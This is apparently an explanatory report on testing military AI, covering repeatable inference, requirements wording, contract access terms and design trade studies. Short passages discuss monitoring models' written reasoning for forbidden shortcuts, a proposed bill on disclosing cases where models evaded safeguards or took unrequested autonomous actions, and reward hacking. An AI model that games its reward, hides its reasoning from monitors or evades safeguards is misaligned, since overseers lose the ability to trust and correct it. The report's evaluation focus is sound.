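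The variation comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. A busy server can therefore calculate slightly different probabilities from a quiet one. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference changes which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

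Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size solves this problem. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a fixed order is often not the fastest. The table compares published measurements by converting each into the computing needed for the same output, assuming that output rises in proportion to hardware.

| Source | Measured effect of fixing the order | Computing needed |
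|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26 | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) | Average time rose by 34% | 1.3 times |
| *LLM-42* (2026) | Output of 11 simultaneous requests fell by 56% when one of them had to be repeatable | 2.3 times |
| Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun* | Output fell by up to 74% | Up to 3.8 times |

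The performance lost in a repeatable mode depends heavily on the model, the workload and the software, so a programme should measure the loss on its own system. LMSYS, which built such a mode for a widely used open-source server program, recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

A method that sacrifices less speed may be on the way. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast software but fix the batch size. Their system reads each prompt separately, then writes answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. It produced between 15 and 324 per cent more output than the fixed-order software. It suits a test laboratory that runs thousands of prompts at once better than it suits a small headquarters, because with only one real request in the batch, it was slower than the fixed-order software when the batch had more than 64 places.

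Zhao and colleagues argue mathematically that their system is repeatable, but they tested it on only 32 prompts per model, with answers of at most eight tokens. The answers about Feynman did not diverge until the 103rd token. The researchers also checked that the probabilities of the chosen tokens matched exactly, which is stricter than comparing words, but longer answers would be better evidence.

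Repeatability also requires fixed hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors could change a model's answers, especially for models that reason at length before answering. A model tested in a laboratory may therefore give different answers on the processors at a headquarters.

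A tester who can repeat a run exactly can reproduce a failure, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. Repeating an agent's run also requires recordings of what its tools returned, because a database may give a different answer an hour later. Testers still have to vary the prompts, because a small change in wording may change the answer, and running one prompt 299 times in repeatable mode counts as a single trial.

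They should also run the main trials in the mode that the force will use. If one in 100 answers in the ordinary mode contains a dangerous error, a repeatable mode might produce that answer every time or never, so trials in that mode would not measure the error rate. A sensible arrangement is to measure failure rates in the ordinary mode and use the repeatable mode to diagnose the failures. A programme that requires every order in the field to be reproducible, for example for legal review, would have to use the repeatable mode in the field too and buy the extra computing.

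### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives testers information that a vision network does not provide. If the naval agent reports a ship in the wrong place, its reasoning might show that the radar did not respond and that the agent reused an old position. However, the written reasoning is only partial evidence of how the model reached its answer, because it may omit something that influenced the answer.

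Monitorability is how well a person or another model can use what a model writes to predict something about its behaviour, such as whether it took a forbidden shortcut. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by OpenAI's Guan, Wang and colleagues, found most of the leading models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors generally did better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions.

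Monitorability generally rose when models reasoned for longer, and larger models tended to be less monitorable than smaller ones at the same level of capability. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, get similar performance and see more of the reasoning. This takes more computing and slows the answers. OpenAI has since reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, so programmes need to measure monitorability again for each new model.

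Reading the reasoning is also slow, since an agent may write thousands of words in one task. Developers often use a second language model as a judge, but Richard and colleagues report that none did well on every type of task in the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges. Judges also changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the marking instructions but kept the same meaning. Richard and colleagues recommend using judges for exploration and sorting, not for certification.

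Testers can estimate how much a judge model misses by having people check a random sample of the runs it did not flag. Suppose it reads the records of 10,000 runs and flags 300. If people check 299 of the other 9,700 and find no problems, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged runs contain a problem that people can recognise. Up to about 97 runs could still contain one.

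### What different kinds of access allow

How much of this testing is possible depends on how the force gets access to the model. If the vendor hosts it, testers send text to the vendor's servers and receive answers. If the model has open weights, testers can download its parameters and run it themselves. Some vendors may keep the parameters private but share information such as the model's full reasoning, token probabilities or records of the training data. Government testers get this information only if the contract provides for it.

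| What testers want to do | Hosted access | Open weights | Hosted access with internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary inputs and compare outputs | Yes, within the vendor's limits | Yes | Yes, within the vendor's limits |
| Keep an old version for comparison | Only while the vendor offers it | Yes | Only while the vendor offers it |
| Control batch size and hardware | No | Yes | Usually no |
| Study the model's internal numbers | No | Yes | Only those supplied |
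| Check the training data | No | Only if the developer publishes it | Only what the vendor supplies |
| Hide test questions from the vendor | No | Yes | No |

Open weights allow the most tests, but they do not make it clear how a model works. Researchers have traced complete circuits only in much smaller networks, and testers cannot tell from the parameters whether the developers trained the model on the test questions. The force also has to provide the computers and staff to run the model. If the best open model is not good enough for the job, the buyer has to choose between performance and access to the weights.

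Testers have little control over repeatability when they use a hosted model. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which the gap between the best and worst possible scores from repeated runs reached 70 per cent, at settings that should have given identical answers. A test team that ran the benchmark once could have reported a figure far from the model's usual performance.

Model internals supplied by the vendor can fill some of these gaps, but testers have to trust the vendor's account of what it has supplied. As an intermediate arrangement, the vendor could install its model on the government's own network. Testers could then keep their questions private and, if the vendor agreed, keep using one version for as long as they needed. The May 2026 agreements put commercial models on classified networks, but the public accounts do not cover what testers may inspect there.

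Those agreements did not include Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Such disputes can also affect testing, because a programme that has to switch to another vendor's model must repeat its trials.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would make large AI contractors tell the Pentagon more. According to Vincent, it would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose:

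- their security practices, and who has access to the model's parameters and training;
- suspected incidents that affect the security, integrity or availability of the technology;
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had requested.

The companies would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour once they had found it to be material. These reports would help testers decide what to look for, but would not by themselves let testers run or inspect a model. The bill's main purpose is to protect against security threats.

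### The Pentagon's evaluation harness

If vendors release new models every few months, testers need a fast way to compare them. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an "evaluation harness" under a programme known as Mystic Depot (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, 2026).

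A harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, scores the answers and produces a report. The agencies wanted one that could test any vendor's AI on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. It would load and evaluate new models automatically, simulate poor communications, run automated attacks and let experts review the results.

The agencies also asked for a way to develop benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which the harness would score models. ExecutiveGov reports that the benchmarks should break a mission into measurable tasks, use open models to set baselines and resist gaming, in which a vendor tunes a model to the test without making it better at the job. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civil agency, has since announced a platform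 that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping the data exclusive should make gaming harder.

The most useful requirement may be to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. In an invented example, staff officers find 70 per cent of the errors in a set of plans, a model finds 80 per cent, and officers using the model find 76 per cent. A benchmark that tested only the model would not show that the officers had rejected some of the model's correct warnings.

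Such a harness would help most with changes that vendors make, because testers could run the same tasks on the old and new versions within days. It would help less with an agent whose memory has changed in service, unless testers could load that memory into the harness. Peck reported in Military Times that the agencies wanted "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". That is fair to bidders, but it may limit the harness to what every vendor's model can provide, mostly text input and output. Programmes with open weights or vendor-supplied internals would need further tools to use them.

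Companies had 13 days to respond, until 24 March. No winner appears to have been publicly announced by early October 2026, so it is unclear whether test teams have a working harness or are still building their own.

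## What can test staff change while requirements and contracts are written?

An evaluation harness can compare only the models that bidders offer, and by then the written requirement has already ruled out many designs. Suppose an army's first draft for the reconnaissance drone contains four sentences:

| Draft requirement | Effect on the design |
|---|---|
| Recognise 40 types of vehicle from any angle | A neural network is almost the only candidate |
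| Answer within 50 milliseconds without a radio link | The model has to fit the onboard computer, probably after compression |
| Report the estimated distance to each vehicle | Some component has to produce a readable distance, which an end-to-end network may never do |
| Recognise a new type of vehicle within a week of its first sighting | Developers have to retrain often, so testers have to retest often |

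The Department of Defense treats AI as a design choice and advises against making it an explicit requirement, but people can still commit to a technique unintentionally by writing requirements that never mention AI. Testers can tell them how much testing each requirement would create while the wording is still easy to change. For example, if the army could wait three months instead of a week for a new vehicle type to be added to the system, it would face about four rounds of retesting a year instead of as many as 52.

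The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems uses the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool to show two ways drafting goes wrong. In the first, engineers with no background in autonomy write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and that it "shall grasp the tool", a contradiction because the tool is an object. They can fix this by listing the forbidden objects, but then the arm may hit anything missing from the list. In the second, reviewers delete every statement about behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with almost nothing to work from.

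The department advises writers to specify what the system must achieve, and how only when the method matters. They should also state which decisions the system will make and record the conditions they assume. Plans written for human crews omit much of this because people can work it out for themselves.

Testers reading a draft need to know what they would measure, under which conditions, what evidence would show whether the system meets the requirement, and whether the programme can afford to collect it.

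### Rewriting "as well as a human"

The requirement "The system shall detect targets as well as a human" fails on all these counts. The Department of Defense uses almost the same wording as an example of a requirement that is hard to establish. "As well as a human" could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak performance, average performance or how rarely the system performs badly.

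Suppose 20 trained analysts look for tanks in the same images. The best finds 94 per cent of them, the weakest 62 and the average analyst 81 (90 in daylight and 72 at dusk). A drone that finds 83 per cent at both times does better than the average analyst overall but worse in daylight, and it scores 11 points below the best analyst. The vendor could therefore claim that the drone met the requirement while the army denied it.

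Measuring the human baseline precisely also takes many participants. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) notes that testers can recruit tens of participants at best for most systems. If the analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 20 analysts is uncertain by nearly 4 points either way, however many images each one sees. Comparing a success rate with the baseline also takes more trials than measuring that rate alone. With n trials, the variance of one success rate p is p(1 − p)/n. The difference between two such rates has about twice that variance, so each side needs 2n trials for the same precision, or 4n in total.

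The department's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends human proficiency standards as baselines, though it accepts that suitable standards may not exist. But its guidebook on AI warns that human baselines are ill-defined, especially for the tasks most likely to be given to AI. A programme can reconcile the two by using a study of analysts to choose a number, then putting only that number in the requirement.

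Each rewrite below removes one fault and exposes another:

| Wording | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Detects targets as well as a human | Nobody knows which human |
| Detects tanks as well as the average trained analyst | The average changes with the analysts and the light |
| Reports at least 90% of tanks | A drone that calls everything a tank would pass |
| Also reports fewer than 1% of other vehicles as tanks | A good average can hide failures over snow |
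| Meets the 90% limit in each terrain, by day and at dusk | A lucky run of trials could pass a bad drone |
| Shows both limits with 95% confidence | The next version may be worse |

The requirement should also cover the operator. Helmer and colleagues note that a system whose AI is 95 per cent reliable may do worse in use than one at 90 per cent whose errors people can correct more easily. If operators correct one in ten of the first system's errors and seven in ten of the second's, the results are right 95.5 per cent of the time with the first system and 97 per cent with the second. But if operators also overruled 2 per cent of the second system's correct answers, its score would fall to 95.2 per cent, slightly below the first. Many programmes assume that a person will catch the machine's mistakes, and Helmer says the field does not generally test that assumption effectively.

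A usable version might read:

> The drone and a trained operator shall report at least 90 per cent of tanks that are 300 to 900 metres away and at least half visible. This limit applies separately in desert, forest and snow, by day and at dusk. Across these conditions, in the proportions expected in service, the drone and operator shall report fewer than 1 per cent of other vehicles as tanks. Trials shall show each limit with 95 per cent confidence, at sites the developer has not used. After any change to the model, software, camera or onboard computer, testers shall rerun the stored test images. They shall repeat the flights if the new version gets wrong more than 1 per cent of the images that the old version got right.

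Testers can now work out how much testing the requirement needs. To show that the system meets the 90 per cent limit in one combination of terrain and light, they need 61 independent sightings of tanks with no more than two misses. For six combinations, they need 366 sightings. To show that it meets the limit on false reports, they need another 473 sightings of other vehicles with at most one error, for a total of 839.

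This requirement is also stricter than it looks. A drone that misses only 3 per cent of tanks has a 72 per cent chance of passing in each combination, but only a 14 per cent chance of passing in all six. Testing with 103 sightings per combination and allowing up to five misses in each raises the chance of passing all six to 57 per cent, but requires 252 more sightings in total. The army can fund the extra sightings, ask for a better drone, or accept a looser limit in conditions that matter less. The department suggests that once testers have fully characterised a system, a programme may be able to accept a shortfall on one measure if the system exceeds its target on another and the mission still succeeds.

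### Rewriting "explainable"

"The system shall be explainable" has a similar fault, because no trial could show that a system had failed to meet it. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges developers to consider early what operators will need explained. It argues that tactics a model learns in training may perform better but put off the testers and operators who have to accept them. It also calls for responsible-AI offices, programme staff and engineers to turn ethical principles into measures that testers can assess.

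For the drone, writers could replace the adjective with a person, a question and a time limit:

| Who | What they must be able to find out | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether the drone is outside the conditions in which it passed its trials | 5 seconds |
| Operator | Which image led to a report, and how old the position data is | 15 seconds |
| Tester | The input, model version and output of each component for any report in the past 30 days | One working day |
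| Accident investigator | Which training images showed a given type of vehicle, and who labelled them | Ten working days |

The first two rows need trials with people. If the army wants at least 80 per cent of operators to answer correctly in time, a trial of 30 operators with no more than two failures would show this with 95 per cent confidence. Helmer and colleagues consider a trial of this size realistic. Testers should score the answers rather than ask operators how clear they found the display.

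Nothing in the table requires an interpretable model. Good logs and data records would satisfy the last two rows even for an opaque network. If the army also required testers to be able to state the rule the drone uses to tell a tank from a bus, it would probably exclude most neural networks and might lose accuracy. The people writing the requirements can then decide whether they need testers to know the rule enough to risk losing accuracy.

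The same method works for human control. Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense says programmes will need to turn this into a testable hypothesis. One might be that an operator supervising two drones can cancel a strike within eight seconds of learning that a bus has entered the target area, in at least 95 per cent of trials. Speed is only part of judgement, so testers would also need to check whether operators cancel the right strikes.

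### Trying out the plan for use

These limits assume a concept of employment that an early trial may show to be unworkable. Suppose one analyst is to watch four drones. In a trial with recorded flights and an early version of the recogniser, each drone raises 12 alerts an hour and each alert takes two minutes to check, so four drones give the analyst 96 minutes of work every hour.

The army could give each analyst two drones and train twice as many analysts. Alternatively, developers could raise the score needed for an alert. Suppose this halves the number of alerts but cuts the share of tanks found from 90 to 82 per cent. If the requirement is already set at 90 per cent, it rules out the second option before anyone has considered it.

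The department recommends trying several plans against models of the system as soon as early design work has shown roughly how the system behaves. Developers, testers and users then have evidence to use if they later have to change the plan or the design. Before any model exists, they can use a simpler method, in which a team draws each step of the mission on a storyboard and operators point out where it goes wrong. Small, cheap drones can stand in for the real one in early flights, although they may lack its computing power, and the flights may not reveal faults that appear only in the complete system.

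Early trials also show how people respond to a design. Some analysts start to ignore alerts after a run of false ones, while others accept all of the machine's output. A programme can reduce this variation by training or selecting its users, and some designs may produce less of it than others. CNAS recommends embedding operators with developers early in a programme, when design changes are cheaper. An embedded operator could have noticed the 96 minutes of work before any trial, but trials are still necessary because one or two people cannot represent the range of users.

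The department names two further risks that deserve early trials, outlier behaviour and reward hacking. Improving a model's average performance can make its worst errors worse, so a programme needs to measure both from the first versions. How much the worst errors matter depends on the mission. Testers know which conditions the requirement covers, so they can advise on where to look for these errors and how thoroughly.

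The department's guidebook applies the idea of reward hacking to all machine learning, because every method adjusts a model's parameters to improve some score. It compares the problem to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets careless work. Testers can look for it by comparing the training score with mission results across successive versions:

| Version | Training score | Patrols that found the tank |
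|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 66% |

In this invented case, the score has stopped tracking the mission by version 3. With few patrols per version, the drop could be chance, so testers would want more patrols before drawing a conclusion. If the drop is real, developers have to change what they reward and retrain the recogniser. They can do that fairly cheaply while it is a prototype, but not after other teams have built the rest of the drone around it.

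### Contract terms that keep a system testable

Testers cannot carry out the checks in the requirement unless the contract gives them the data and access. Six terms matter most:

| Term | What testers can do with it | Why a contractor may resist |
|---|---|---|
| A list of components that contain AI | Find learned models inside bought-in parts | It reveals design choices and suppliers |
| Training and validation data, with labels | Look for gaps, wrong labels and overlap with test images | The data may be the firm's main asset |
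| The model, its parameters and training settings | Repeat the developer's results and search for weak spots | A rival who obtained them could copy the product |
| Diagnostic logs in a readable format | Trace a failure to one component | Logs cost money and may expose faults |
| Independent test data that the contractor never sees | Get a score that the developer could not tune for | The developer cannot study its own failures |
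| Notice of every change | Decide what to retest before the new version flies | It slows updates |

The list of AI components comes from CNAS, which warns of "hidden AI" that users and testers may not know about. If a drone's camera sharpens its images with a small neural network, a supplier's update to the camera could change the images the recogniser receives, and testers would have no reason to check the camera.

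*DoD Manual 5000.101* covers most of the others. Under the manual, operational and live-fire testers are to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, the models and the training methods. (Live-fire testing covers how well systems survive attack and how lethal their weapons are.) The Department of Defense also wants access to safety documents, software emulations and descriptions of the interfaces. The manual's list of contract inputs does not include notice of changes, though two of its other requirements are of little use if the contractor can change a model without telling anyone. The programme manager has to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and test plans have to specify when and how often developers train the models.

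Standard procurement clauses may not secure these terms. The department's AI guidebook warns that access to data and models will need "special care and attention" under the usual federal rules. It cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as finding that nobody had yet provided AI-specific guidance for buying major systems that contain AI.

Contractors often have good reasons to withhold information. A firm may have spent years building a synthetic image generator, and revealing how it works could cost the firm far more than copying the files. The department advises testers to explain what the information is worth to the programme in time, money and the quality of the evaluation. It also suggests inviting bids at several levels of disclosure.

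Suppose a bidder asks for an extra $2 million to show its training data. Without the data, testers plan 600 flights across all terrains. The data might show that the only weak spot is snow, where every image came from one valley, so testers would need only 200 flights. At $8,000 a flight, that would save $3.2 million. But the army would pay the $2 million whether or not it saved anything, and the data might instead reveal five weak spots, which would improve the evaluation but make the trials longer.

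A contract can also let testers inspect the data on the contractor's computers without receiving a copy. This protects the firm's property but lets the firm see what they look at. Their access may also end with the contract, just when a fielded model needs retesting. Test results from earlier versions are less sensitive and still useful, since they show how much the system's behaviour tends to change with each update, but the contract has to require the developer to keep them. If the trials need typical users, or instruments to measure operators under heavy workload, the contract may have to cover those too.

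Testers have the most influence before there is a draft contract. When a programme asks industry for information, companies learn from its questions what they will have to disclose. A firm that learns this early can include the cost of disclosure in its bid or collect the data in a form it is willing to share.

### Keeping the test data independent

The manual separates four sets of data. Developers use training data to fit the model and validation data to tune its settings. Developers and testers share a third set, the test data, so that they evaluate the model in the same way. The fourth is the independent test data, which developers never see. Programme managers have to work with the test organisations to appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test sets.

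Even hidden test data becomes a less reliable measure if developers receive a score each time they submit a model. Suppose a contractor submits 50 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and the hidden set contains 400 images. Chance gives each score a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 will score about 93.4 per cent on average, and the contractor will deliver that version. Real versions of one model resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller. A contract can limit the inflation by capping the number of scored submissions and reserving some images for the final trial.

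The manual also requires the independent set to represent operations and to include unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs, but these two aims conflict. In the AI guidebook, the department warns that a statistically representative set is not enough for rare but important events and may even be counterproductive. If 1 per cent of sightings occur in snow at dusk, a representative set of 1,000 images will include about ten of them. Testers can keep one part of the set representative, to estimate the overall failure rate, and fill another part with rare cases, as long as they score the two separately.

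The manual says that the set is expected to grow over time and that requirements and test plans should define how. The trusted agent should keep the original images as a fixed core. Otherwise, a lower score for a new version could mean either a worse model or harder images.

### Who has to be consulted, and when?

The American manual requires each programme's test working group to include experts in AI or autonomy. The group must "inform program requirements, requests for proposals, and acquisition contracts". The manual sets no date for this, but the group has to give its input on a request for proposals before the programme issues it. The manual does not let testers block a requirement they consider untestable, so a programme manager could hear their objections and still issue the request unchanged.

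The requirements process has changed since the department wrote its guidance. The AI guidebook assumes the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which a council of senior officers approved what the services wanted to buy. The guidebook reviews each mandatory JCIDS requirement and finds that AI makes little difference to how testers handle most of them.

In August 2025 the defence secretary and his deputy ordered the end of JCIDS, the Pentagon's joint requirements process, within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The order also tells the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to stop approving the services' own requirement documents as far as the law allows, and calls for "earlier and more rigorous engagement with industry" (Department of War, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process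 to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*). The council now ranks the main operational problems facing the joint force, and a new board recommends funding for promising solutions.

The replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026, according to a Military Health System Research Symposium briefing (MHSRS, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, 2026). Bertuca reports that the new process gives the services more authority and ties requirements more closely to funding (*Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*, 2026).

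The guidebook's advice on wording does not depend on JCIDS and still holds, but testers now have to take it to the army's own requirements staff, who decide whether the drone's draft says "as well as a human". The joint council is less likely to review that sentence afterwards. Earlier talks with industry could help testers if they attend, because companies would hear about data access before they settle their designs, but without testers the talks could fix a design sooner than JCIDS did.

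The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets out Britain's main policy, Joint Service Publication 936, in its first part. The policy requires the ministry's AI to follow the law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also covers assurance and requirements that apply throughout a system's life, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*).

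Published accounts of the British policy focus on who is responsible for compliance. Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance (UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*). The American manual instead names the testers who must contribute to requirements and contracts. A senior officer may have more power than an American working group to stop a bad draft, but may not notice that a clause is untestable unless a tester points it out.

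The second part of the British policy, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public in July 2025. Military Ethics' *JSP 936* told readers to ask their contacts in the ministry or its science laboratory for it. A company without such contacts could not check its design against the toolkit before bidding.

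## How is the cost of testing weighed when designs are compared?

Once an army has settled its requirement for the reconnaissance drone, several designs may still satisfy it. Engineers compare them in a trade study. They list the designs, choose criteria such as success rate, price and delivery date, and estimate how each design would do on each criterion. They also set limits that every design must meet, such as a maximum take-off weight. The programme manager then chooses a design.

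The Department of Defense argues that testers should forecast the test burden of each candidate design. The forecast matters most when the design expected to perform best would also take much longer to test. If a trade study used the same testing budget for every candidate, it would favour that design, and programme managers would learn the true cost only after choosing it.

The department says only that the testing burden belongs in the comparison "under some circumstances", and it leaves the estimates to testers with experience of planning trials. Those estimates have to cover more than the trials themselves. Learned models need training and test data, which somebody has to check. Approvals for airworthiness, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons raise further questions about that data and about the model's worst-case behaviour. Monitoring and retesting the system to keep it working after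 fielding could also take substantial work.

### An illustrative comparison

Suppose the army is comparing three drone designs (the figures are invented). The first uses written rules and finds its tank on 82 per cent of patrols. The second uses a neural network and does so on 94 per cent. The third adds a monitor and a rule-based fallback to the network, and finds its tank on about 93 per cent, because false alarms switch some patrols to the weaker fallback.

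The army also wants evidence that fewer than 1 flight in 100 involves a dangerous error, which takes 299 trials without a failure. Every software release needs a separate set of trials for each condition in which the drone might behave differently. Engineers can read the rules to see where the output changes, so they settle on four conditions, and they plan two releases. For the network, they allow for twelve conditions because they can't read it, and six releases because they expect to retrain it often.

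In the monitored design, the safety claim depends on the monitor and the fallback, each of which has two releases. The network still has six releases, but testers measure only its performance, using 60 trials per condition.

| Design | What testers check | Conditions | Releases | Trials each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Safety | 4 | 2 | 299 | 2,392 |
| Network alone | Safety | 12 | 6 | 299 | 21,528 |
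| Monitored network | Fallback | 4 | 2 | 299 | 2,392 |
| Monitored network | Monitor | 6 | 2 | 299 | 3,588 |
| Monitored network | Performance | 12 | 6 | 60 | 4,320 |
| Monitored network | All three | | | | 10,300 |

The unmonitored network's success rate on patrols is 12 percentage points higher than that of the rules, but it needs nine times as many trials. Adding the monitor lowers the network's success rate by one percentage point and cuts the number of trials by more than half. If every trial is a flight and the test range can manage 4,000 flights a year, each release of the unmonitored network takes about 11 months to test, so the army could hardly update it more than once a year.

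These totals are minimums, because they assume that no trial fails. A drone that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flights has a 79 per cent chance of completing 2,392 trials without one, but only a 12 per cent chance of completing 21,528. The programme would need to budget for repairs and repeated tests, or for longer tests that allow an occasional failure.

The total for the monitored network also depends on testing the monitor only twice. A retrained network may make new kinds of mistakes that the monitor misses. If testers repeated the monitor's trials for all six releases of the network, the total would rise from 10,300 to 17,476, and most of the saving would disappear.

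Engineers should also be wary of scoring a mixed design by taking a point between the scores of two simpler ones. The Systems Engineering Research Center's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) describes a simulation by Aditya Singh of George Washington University, in which an uncrewed vehicle crossed a minefield under human control, AI control or a mixture of the two. The crossing time and the number of explosives struck did not change steadily as the AI took on more control. The mixtures involved people, so the result may not apply to a network with an automatic fallback, but it is a good reason to simulate the combination before scoring it.

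### How the retest rule changes the result

The network's developer might propose repeating only a tenth of the trials for each release after the first. The first release would still need 3,588 trials, but the other five would need about 359 each, reducing the total from 21,528 to 5,382. The unmonitored network would then need about half as many trials as the monitored one, although neither design has changed. Repeating fewer trials would save 16,146, compared with the 11,228 saved by adding the monitor.

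The comparison changes again if every design follows the same rule:

| Retesting after the first release | Written rules | Network alone | Monitored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial | 2,392 | 21,528 | 10,300 |
| A tenth, for the network alone | 2,392 | 5,382 | 10,300 |
| A tenth, for all designs | 1,316 | 5,382 | 4,369 |

The unmonitored network comes out ahead of the monitored one only when it gets an allowance that the other designs don't. Such an allowance would be hard to defend, because engineers can usually trace the effects of changing written rules better than the effects of retraining. For the first release alone, the monitored network needs slightly more trials than the unmonitored one, 3,710 against 3,588. The monitored network's advantage comes entirely from later releases, so a trade study that covers only initial fielding would not show it.

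To justify repeating only a tenth of the trials, testers would first need to know which faults the shorter test could miss. It would have about 30 trials in each condition instead of 299. If retraining raised the rate of dangerous errors over snow to 2 per cent, twice the limit, 30 trials there would have a 45 per cent chance of revealing it, compared with more than 99 per cent for the full 299.

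Testers could accept the weaker test if they had reason to believe that results from the previous release still applied, but with an opaque network they may have no such reason. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue that testers cannot infer how a black-box system will behave in situations they have not tried. They recommend building in transparency at the design stage, or else using early tests to work out what drives the system's decisions.

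A good track record helps, but building one is slow and expensive. If five updates in a row pass full retesting, the army can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 45 per cent of updates introduce a fault that the tests would find. Fully testing the first three releases and a tenth of each later one would take 11,840 trials, more than fully testing the monitored network would take.

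The amount of retesting could depend on what each update changes. *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) recommends a single test for a system that stays fixed, periodic tests for one that developers update at intervals, and nearly continuous testing for one that learns in service. If updates arrive more often than periodic tests, faults can reach users between tests. Continuous testing requires a baseline, a long enough history to detect drift, and criteria that trigger a test.

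The drone programme could borrow the trigger and fully retest any condition in which the old and new versions disagreed on many of the stored test images. If each update required full tests in three of the twelve conditions and a tenth of the trials in the other nine, the network would need about 9,400 trials in all. This rule is easier to justify than running a tenth of the trials in every condition, though it could still miss a change that doesn't show up on the stored images.

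The design also partly determines the number of releases. Porter and colleagues warn that over-optimising a system for one task can raise its performance on that task but make it more expensive to upgrade or adapt later. They want testers to measure flexibility as well as performance. They also suggest fielding a hard-to-certify system's least risky capability first, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with riskier ones. For example, the army could begin with a drone that only flags images for an analyst, then use its records to decide whether to let it send coordinates to the artillery.

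### Weighted scores and minimum thresholds

The programme manager still has to set a higher success rate against thousands of extra trials. A common method is to give each design a score from 0 to 100 on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where the weights w add up to 1. In the table below, the first two rows use success rates as scores. A design's score for ease of testing is 100 if it needs no trials and 0 if it needs 25,000. The network's score for ease of testing assumes that it alone gets the one-tenth retest rule.

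| Criterion | Weight | Written rules | Network alone | Monitored network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success across all conditions | 60% | 82 | 94 | 93 |
| Success over snow, the worst condition | 10% | 78 | 50 | 76 |
| Ease of testing | 30% | 90 | 78 | 59 |
| Weighted total | | 84.0 | 84.8 | 81.1 |

The unmonitored network ranks first, although it fails on half of its patrols over snow. It succeeds 98 per cent of the time in the other eleven conditions, so its average is 94 per cent. Over snow it is 26 points behind the monitored network, but that result has a weight of 10 per cent, so the gap lowers its total score by only 2.6 points. Its advantage in ease of testing more than makes up for this loss, but would not benefit a brigade in the Arctic.

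The result also depends heavily on the weights and on how much testing must be repeated, and a manager who saw only the totals would not know this. If the manager moves 10 percentage points of weight from overall success to success over snow, the written rules score highest, at 83.6, against 80.4 for the network and 79.4 for the monitored network. Under the original weights, the network's total drops from 84.8 to 65.6 if testers have to repeat every trial for each release.

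Under fixed thresholds, a strength on one criterion cannot make up for an unacceptable weakness on another. Suppose the army requires at least 90 per cent success overall, at least 70 per cent in every condition, and no more than 12,000 trials. The written rules fail the first threshold and the unmonitored network fails the second, which leaves only the monitored network, the design with the lowest weighted total.

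The Department of Defense makes a similar point about the scores that developers use for recognisers. Precision is the share of the drone's tank reports that are correct, and recall is the share of tanks that it reports. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

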